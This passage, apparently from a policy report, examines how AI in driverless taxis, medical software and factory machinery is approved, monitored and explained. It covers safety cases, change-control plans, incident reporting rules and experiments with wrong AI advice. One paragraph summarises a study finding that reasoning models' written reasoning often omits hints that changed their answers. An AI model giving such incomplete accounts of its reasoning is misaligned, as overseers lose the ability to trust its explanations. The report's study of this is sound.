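The new UN driving rules depend heavily on such files. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

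A safety case has claims, arguments and evidence. For the taxi, one claim would be that it does not hit wheelchair users at night. The argument is that it detects them at 40 metres and can stop in 29, and the evidence is test T-207 and the braking trials. The case also assumes a top speed of 30 mph. If somebody in operations opens a 40 mph road to the taxis, the stopping distance grows to 49 metres and the claim becomes false, even though no engineer has changed the software. The file has to link the top speed to the claim so that someone notices the problem.

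The safety management system supports the safety case by setting out who may approve a release, how staff report hazards, and how managers check that people follow the procedures. *Developing a Safety Management System for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry* (2024) emphasises better decisions, internal controls, workforce involvement and acting before accidents happen. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft global technical regulation by the law firm Sidley, says the system must cover the vehicle's whole life and undergo periodic independent audits, both internal and external.

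Depending on the country, the approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The review is harder if one company supplies the ADS and another builds the car. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Britain has considered approving the ADS separately, which would avoid repeating the same assessment for every vehicle, but warned that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

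### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The main criticism of safety cases is that their writers already know what they are supposed to conclude. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that someone asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that analysts do better when they try to show it is unsafe.

The worst known example is the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that people widely believed the aircraft was safe anyway, which had undermined its safety case. BAE Systems, which prepared the case, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

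Defenders of safety cases answer that an independent assessor should challenge the argument. Under the draft UN text, authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to Sidley. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, a proposal for Britain, recommends auditing the management system before approval and periodically during deployment. But an independent assessor helps only if it examines the safety case thoroughly. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing in that role.

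HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering consultancy, suggested giving the regulator a safety case report because the full safety cases may be impractical to scrutinise. But the manufacturer would then choose what goes into the report, much as Cruise chose what to tell regulators about its crash.

An assessor can avoid this problem by picking hazards at random and tracing each one through the original records. If 5% of hazards have a broken chain of records, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

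In October 2026 Britain listed requirements in UN Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Guidance for manufacturers and authorities is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The regulation could take effect about two months earlier, so the first applicants may have to work from draft guidance.

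### Approving a change

An approval covers the system as it was when the approval was granted. Manufacturers would leave known faults in place for longer if every retrained model needed a new approval, but without any new approvals, the original would soon mean little for the system in use.

The FDA can review planned changes to a device in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress authorised in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device and may later make the changes it describes without a new application, provided the device keeps its intended use. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

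In an invented example, the FDA has authorised version 3.0 of a mammogram software product with a plan that lets the manufacturer retrain the model for a new make of X-ray machine. Under the plan, overall sensitivity must not fall, specificity may fall by at most one percentage point, and sensitivity in any listed subgroup by at most three.

1. The manufacturer collects images from the new machine at six hospitals and checks them against the data specification. None of these hospitals supplied test images.
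2. It retrains the model and freezes it as version 3.1.
3. It runs both versions on the same test set, which contains 500 cancers, 200 of them in women with dense breasts.

| Version | All cancers found | Found in dense breasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 440 of 500 (88.0%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |
| 3.1 | 442 of 500 (88.4%) | 152 of 200 (76%) |
| 3.2 | 448 of 500 (89.6%) | 166 of 200 (83%) |

4. Version 3.1 is slightly better overall but six points worse for dense breasts, so the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.
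5. The manufacturer adds more images of dense breasts and trains version 3.2, which passes, with specificity unchanged.
6. It files the results, updates the instructions, tells hospitals what has changed and watches the new version's performance. It does not need to ask the FDA again.

The fifth step is risky because a manufacturer that keeps retraining until a version passes on the same 500 cancers may end up with a model that works well only on those cases. The protocol should limit the number of attempts or require a new test set for each one.

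The plan would not let the manufacturer sell version 3.2 for clearing normal mammograms without a radiologist, because that is a new intended use. The arrangement's weakness is that although the FDA approves the method in advance, nobody outside the company has to see the results before patients are affected. A hospital can partly make up for this by asking for the subgroup results and testing the new version on its own past cases before switching.

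For vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing software updates, certified for up to three years. The manufacturer must determine whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the authority must extend the approval before the manufacturer releases the update. Inspectors can use an identification number for the approved software to check what a car is running, and the European Commission's rules create a separate number for the automated driving system.

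*National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) lists mandatory counterparts in China and Japan but none in the United States. A US manufacturer can therefore update its fleet without prior federal approval, and NHTSA checks afterwards if something goes wrong. NHTSA is now checking Waymo's school bus recall, almost a year after the update.

Under machinery law, a "substantial modification" makes a factory legally a manufacturer. A retrained model need not count as such a modification if the manufacturer planned for retraining in the original risk assessment. This resembles the FDA's approach, but under machinery law usually no authority has reviewed the plan. IEC 61508 has stricter engineering requirements, including an analysis of what the change affects and a return to the earliest development stage affected. For a new detection model in the robot cell, that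 normally means returning to the data specification.

### Getting field experience back into the file

Laws require companies to report certain events, but they differ widely in what counts and how fast the report must arrive.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer | Critical occurrences, such as collisions, and other significant ones | Depends on the type of occurrence |
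| NHTSA's order, as amended in June 2025 | Companies it names | Crashes with the ADS in use, including those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Five days; less serious ADS crashes monthly |
| EU medical device vigilance | Manufacturer | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| US medical device reporting | Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
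| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 if it disrupts critical infrastructure |
| OSHA, US workplaces | Employer | Death; hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours; 24 hours |

The AI Act will add less incident reporting than the table suggests. It does not apply directly to vehicles or machinery, and for medical devices it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device vigilance rules already cover injuries. Its reporting rule, Article 73, will matter more for AI that helps run electricity, gas or water supplies, once the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

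Before the 2025 amendment, NHTSA allowed one day to report the most serious crashes. The four extra days probably matter little for finding patterns, and first reports may be more accurate. The trigger for reporting matters more than the deadline. The taxi that braked late for a handcycle and the car that passed the school bus in Austin did not crash, so this order does not require their owners to report either incident to NHTSA. US device law is better in this respect because it requires reports of malfunctions before anyone gets hurt.

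Most of these deadlines start when the company learns of the event. A manufacturer can meet a 15-day deadline and still report a missed cancer two years after it was missed, if it took that long for the woman to develop symptoms and for the hospital to inform the company.

The UN rules should cover some events that don't involve a crash, but it is not settled which ones. SAE noted in an April 2026 proposal, published by UNECE, that manufacturers need not report a car that reaches a stable stop in an unsafe place. Another proposal on file at UNECE would remove collisions and remote interventions that depart from the safety case from the guidance's list of reportable failures. Collisions would remain reportable under another heading, but it is less clear that a remote assistant's wrong answer would, so the working group should keep that item or move it elsewhere.

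A report is useful only if it leads to changes. The Commission has proposed explicitly linking findings in service to corrective action and a review of the approval, and defining in measurable terms what manufacturers must report. Under draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs, corrections may concern the organisation as well as the ADS. For the handcycle, the technical correction is new data and a new test, and the organisational one might be to invite disabled road users to the next hazard review.

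The Commission also wants early warnings from near misses. It presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of people driving their own cars. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a good result for human drivers, but an ADS may fail in other ways. It also can't measure its distance from a handcycle it hasn't detected, so the company still needs a way for passengers, remote staff and the handcyclist to report what happened.

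## Deciding how far a decision must be explained

When engineers receive a report that a taxi braked late for a handcycle, they want to know why. The cyclist, the regulator and, after an injury, a court may want to know too. Each has a different question, and an answer that satisfies one may be useless to the others.

| Person | When | Question | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Before acting, often within minutes | Should I follow this advice for this patient? | The inputs, any missing data, accuracy in similar patients |
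| Patient | Days to years afterwards | What part did the software play, and can I challenge the decision? | A plain account of the main reasons, and a person to ask |
| Engineer | After a fault report | What makes the model fail, and will the fix work? | The exact model, the failing input, tests that change one thing at a time |
| Investigator | Months afterwards | What led to the harm, and what would have prevented it? | The operational record and the development file |
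| Court | Years afterwards | Was the product defective or somebody careless, and did that cause the injury? | Evidence that meets the legal test |

Suppose mammogram software gives a low score to an image that contains a tumour. A warning that the software is less accurate for dense breasts could help the radiologist before signing. The patient, who learns of the cancer a year later, may mainly want to know whether a person looked at her image. The engineer needs similar images to find out whether the model regularly misses this kind of tumour. A court may care less about how the model works than about whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour.

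People who discuss medical AI online seem more concerned about human oversight than about explanation. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, classified 6,514 Reddit posts in which patients and clinicians raised concerns about security, privacy or trust. Of these posts, 31.6% were about human oversight and 8.6% were about explainability. People may still want an explanation once a decision goes against them.

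### The FDA's test of independent review

US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
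4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is the explanation test. In guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, as well as the inputs and their required quality. It should also describe, in plain language, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also show what is unknown about the individual patient, such as a missing test result.

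One of the agency's examples is software that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. The oncologist sees which studies the software used, how strong each is, which best match the patient, and why one drug ranks above another. The oncologist can check this evidence without knowing how the program works internally. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

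The 2026 revision relaxed the third criterion. A chart for the FDA's 2022 guidance listed risk scores among the outputs that made software a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples show where this leniency ends:

| No enforcement intended | Still regulated as a device | Reason |
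|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | Too little time to review |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury | Too little time to review |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to prompt immediate action | Too little time to review |
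| Summarises a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image | Analyses an image |

In the FDA presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency moved time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth. The agency reasoned that automation bias increases when someone has no time to consider other information, so even a good explanation can't make an urgent recommendation reviewable. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still has not defined "time-critical". A developer whose software predicts an event within a week has to guess whether it qualifies.

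Software that fails the test is still legal, but it remains a device, so the FDA can require evidence that it works. In effect, the law lets a clinician's check replace the FDA's only when the software passes. Mammogram software always falls under the FDA, however well its results are explained, because it analyses images. Software that advises patients directly does too, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

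A weakness of the test is that it concerns only what the software enables a clinician to do. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but it sets no minimum for how many wrong recommendations clinicians must catch.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, its professional users, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. When appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people.

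Manufacturers must provide information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable". They could therefore probably sell an opaque model that gives no reasons for individual results, as long as hospitals can tell what a score means and when to distrust it. Like Article 14, this requirement will not apply directly to machinery, but it will apply directly to medical devices from August 2028 unless the Commission limits it.

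The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a right to the person affected. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. But the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also rest on a system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment. The consequences are uneven:

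- A woman whose cancer the mammogram software missed has no right under Article 86, because that software is high-risk as a medical device and not through Annex III.
- A patient whom software gave low priority in an emergency department may have the right, because Annex III lists emergency triage.
- A factory worker can use it to challenge a decision based on software that evaluates performance, but not to find out why a robot failed to stop.
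- A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi has no such right.
- Annex III includes AI that helps to run critical infrastructure such as electricity supply, but Article 86 excludes it.

The starting date is also open to dispute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that the right covers no systems before then.

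AlgoSoc points out that data protection law takes precedence where it already gives a right to an explanation. That right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In a February 2025 case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. If a radiologist makes a real decision, the case normally falls outside this rule, so the patient has to rely on national health law and the doctor's duty to inform patients.

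### Whether accuracy can replace an explanation

These laws leave open whether a hospital should use an accurate model that nobody can explain. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An interpretable model is one whose actual reasoning a person can follow, such as a short points system. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

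1. An explanation added to an opaque model is a simpler approximation of it. If it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original.
2. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which.
3. People who make high-stakes decisions need to see the real reasoning in order to catch mistakes.
4. An interpretable model can often be just as accurate.
5. So developers should use an interpretable model for such decisions whenever one performs equally well.

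A pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues (2015) supports her. Their interpretable model had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying of pneumonia. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, but this was because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Doctors could see the asthma rule and remove it, whereas an opaque model might have learned the same rule without anyone noticing.

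The claim about equal accuracy is the most disputable. It is well supported for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure. It is harder to defend for images, which consist of millions of pixels, although Rudin's group has built image models that compare parts of a picture with known examples.

The philosopher Alex John London reached a different conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019):

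1. Doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism.
2. Plausible theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be wrong.
3. What justifies a treatment is good evidence that it works.
4. The same standard should apply to a diagnostic model.
5. So a less accurate model is not preferable merely because people can explain it, and hospitals should limit an opaque model to the tasks on which researchers have validated it.

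Flecainide, the heart-rhythm drug that Utah removed from its prescribing pilot, shows the danger of trusting a treatment because its mechanism makes sense. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and flecainide suppresses those beats, so doctors expected it to save lives. In a trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients given flecainide or a similar drug died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

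But a trial shows how a treatment performs on average in the patients enrolled. The asthma rule would have looked accurate in any test on data from hospitals that gave asthma patients extra care. London's argument therefore holds only if the model is tested in a trial of its intended use and the hospital notices when its patients or procedures differ from those in the trial.

Rudin and London disagree less than their titles suggest, since Rudin accepts that accuracy matters and London does not object to an interpretable model that is equally good. The choice is harder when the interpretable model is somewhat worse. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with a disease, an opaque model misses 50 and an interpretable one misses 80. If clinicians catch 10% of the opaque model's misses, 45 remain. The interpretable model leaves fewer patients missed only if clinicians who can see its reasons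 catch more than 35 of its 80 misses, or about 44%, which a hospital can measure.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam concluded that the usual explanations can help developers audit a model over many cases, but can't assure a doctor that a single result is right. One such explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. A heat map can highlight the right part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant. The doctor then assumes that it responded to the signs of pneumonia. The explanation can also be wrong, and usually nobody has measured how often.

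### Experiments with wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. In the experiment, 457 US hospital clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They did two cases alone, then six with AI predictions, three of which came from deliberately biased models. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps as explanations of the predictions.

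The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases. The model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted bone, which shows age, instead of the lungs. This should have been an easy error to spot. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the AI changed that as follows:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
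|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave much of the damage. The experiment supports Ghassemi and her colleagues on heat maps but leaves open whether a written explanation would do better.

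More recent research on heat maps suggests the same. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw a kind of heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people found explanations based on altered images easier to understand and trusted them more, but they were not medical experts, and trust is a poor measure of accuracy.

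Language models can give reasons in words, which a doctor can check against medical knowledge. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of output from OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023): a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning had an accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who got only a diagnosis.

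The apparent benefit of explanation may come from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. Among cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. But a separate analysis of all the cases, adjusted for whether the advice was correct, still favoured the reasoning, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

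When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the plain version 30.6%. With the list, they followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors, but judging by these figures, it did little to stop them from accepting wrong answers.

Some studies are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. It also found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's ability in 11 of 57 studies, though three of those 11 still reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short. A buyer should therefore ask for separate results on wrong advice,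 because an overall average can hide them.

### Reconstructing a manoeuvre

Nobody in a moving car has time to act on an explanation. A person who reads four words a second needs three seconds to read a 12-word sentence, and a car at 30 mph travels 40 metres in that time. A message such as "stopping for a cyclist" may reassure a passenger, but it comes too late for anyone to correct the car. Explanations are useful afterwards, when engineers and investigators reconstruct what happened.

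The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, takes a similar view of the purpose of explanation. The forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) recommends designing AI so that people can explain how particular inputs led to particular decisions, to stop known risks from recurring. By that standard, an explanation of the handcycle incident is good if it lets engineers predict which other cycles the taxi would brake late for.

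Decisions made by older driving systems are easier to explain because these systems have separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path. Investigators of the Uber and Cruise crashes could therefore see which part had failed. An end-to-end model does all of this in one network, so engineers have to experiment instead. They replay the event, change one thing, such as the height of a cycle, and see whether the car now brakes in time.

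Some newer models also state a reason for each manoeuvre. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning along with a planned path, and reports that further training made the reasoning and the planned actions 37% more consistent with each other. This is useful, but a reason can be consistent with an action without having caused it. A model might write "slowing for the pedestrian" when it was actually responding to the brake lights of the car in front.

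The reasoning a language model writes out can omit what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may mention such influences more often, and driving models are trained differently, but a developer should test whether a model's stated reasons match what determined its decisions before relying on them.

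Engineers can test a model's stated reasons by replaying recordings with those reasons removed. Suppose a model outputs "pedestrian" as its reason for braking in 200 recorded stops. Engineers edit the pedestrian out of each recording and run the model again, and it still brakes in 30. In 20 of these, there was also a red light, and the car drives on once they remove both. The pedestrian may still have been a real reason in those 20, because either cause was enough. In the other ten, or 5% of the total, something else made the car brake, and the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. The edited scenes have to look realistic, since the model might otherwise react to the editing.

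### Why factories prefer parts they can verify

A factory can usually avoid relying on the opaque model for safety. In the reactor described earlier, a simple program limits what the AI can do to a valve. If the valve has 1,001 possible positions, there are about a million combinations of current and requested position, and a computer can test the program on every one. A camera model can't be tested that way, because even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has a number of possible versions that is more than 3,000 digits long.

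An explanation also covers less than a test of this kind. It concerns one output, usually after the event, whereas the test shows that the program will never open the valve too far, whatever the AI requests. The program could still fail if its hardware breaks or the engineers chose the wrong limit, but they can check for both problems without understanding the AI.

German companies and researchers, including Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen, contributed to SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023). The roadmap treats safety as a prerequisite for explanation, and a person's ability to understand an explanation as a separate research problem.

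According to the roadmap, the AI itself is hard to verify. Some methods can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a model's decision, but obtaining these proofs tends to reduce accuracy, and the changes they cover may have little relevance to a real factory. A model's confidence can also be too high on inputs unlike its training data. The roadmap dates from 2021 and sets out research to be done, so it does not cover later progress on these methods.

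Explanations still help engineers before a system starts work. At the Japanese chemical plant, engineers retrained the AI when they could not explain its actions. Similarly, heat maps laid over a forklift's camera images might show that the model responds mainly to high-visibility vests. Engineers would then test it on workers without vests, and that test would provide the safety evidence.

### A rule for each industry

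**Medicine.** *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review that would accept accurate but opaque AI for low-risk screening and require a full justification for high-risk treatment. That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't work for a stroke alert, where the risk is high and nobody has time to read a justification. The requirement should depend instead on whether clinicians can check the advice, in the time available, against information that does not come from the model. If they can, the hospital should require the system to show its inputs, any missing data and the supporting evidence. Otherwise, the hospital should require a trial in similar patients and treat any explanation as an extra. When an interpretable model leads to equally good decisions, the hospital should choose it.

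**Driving.** A regulator should approve a vehicle on evidence of how safely it drives, and require the company to be able to replay any serious event with the exact model involved. After such an event, the company should reproduce the failure and show that its correction works in similar scenes. If it can't, it should keep the vehicles out of the conditions where the failure occurred. Investigators can use the model's stated reasons to decide where to look, but should not close an investigation based on them.

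**Industry.** Where a simple component can keep people safe, the plant should use and verify it, even if the AI comes with good explanations. Where a person has to act on the AI's output, the plant should ask for explanations. For example, a maintenance worker who receives a diagnosis of a failing pump should also get the readings behind it. If only an opaque model can detect the danger, the plant should keep people and the machine apart, because an explanation can't make up for missing test evidence.
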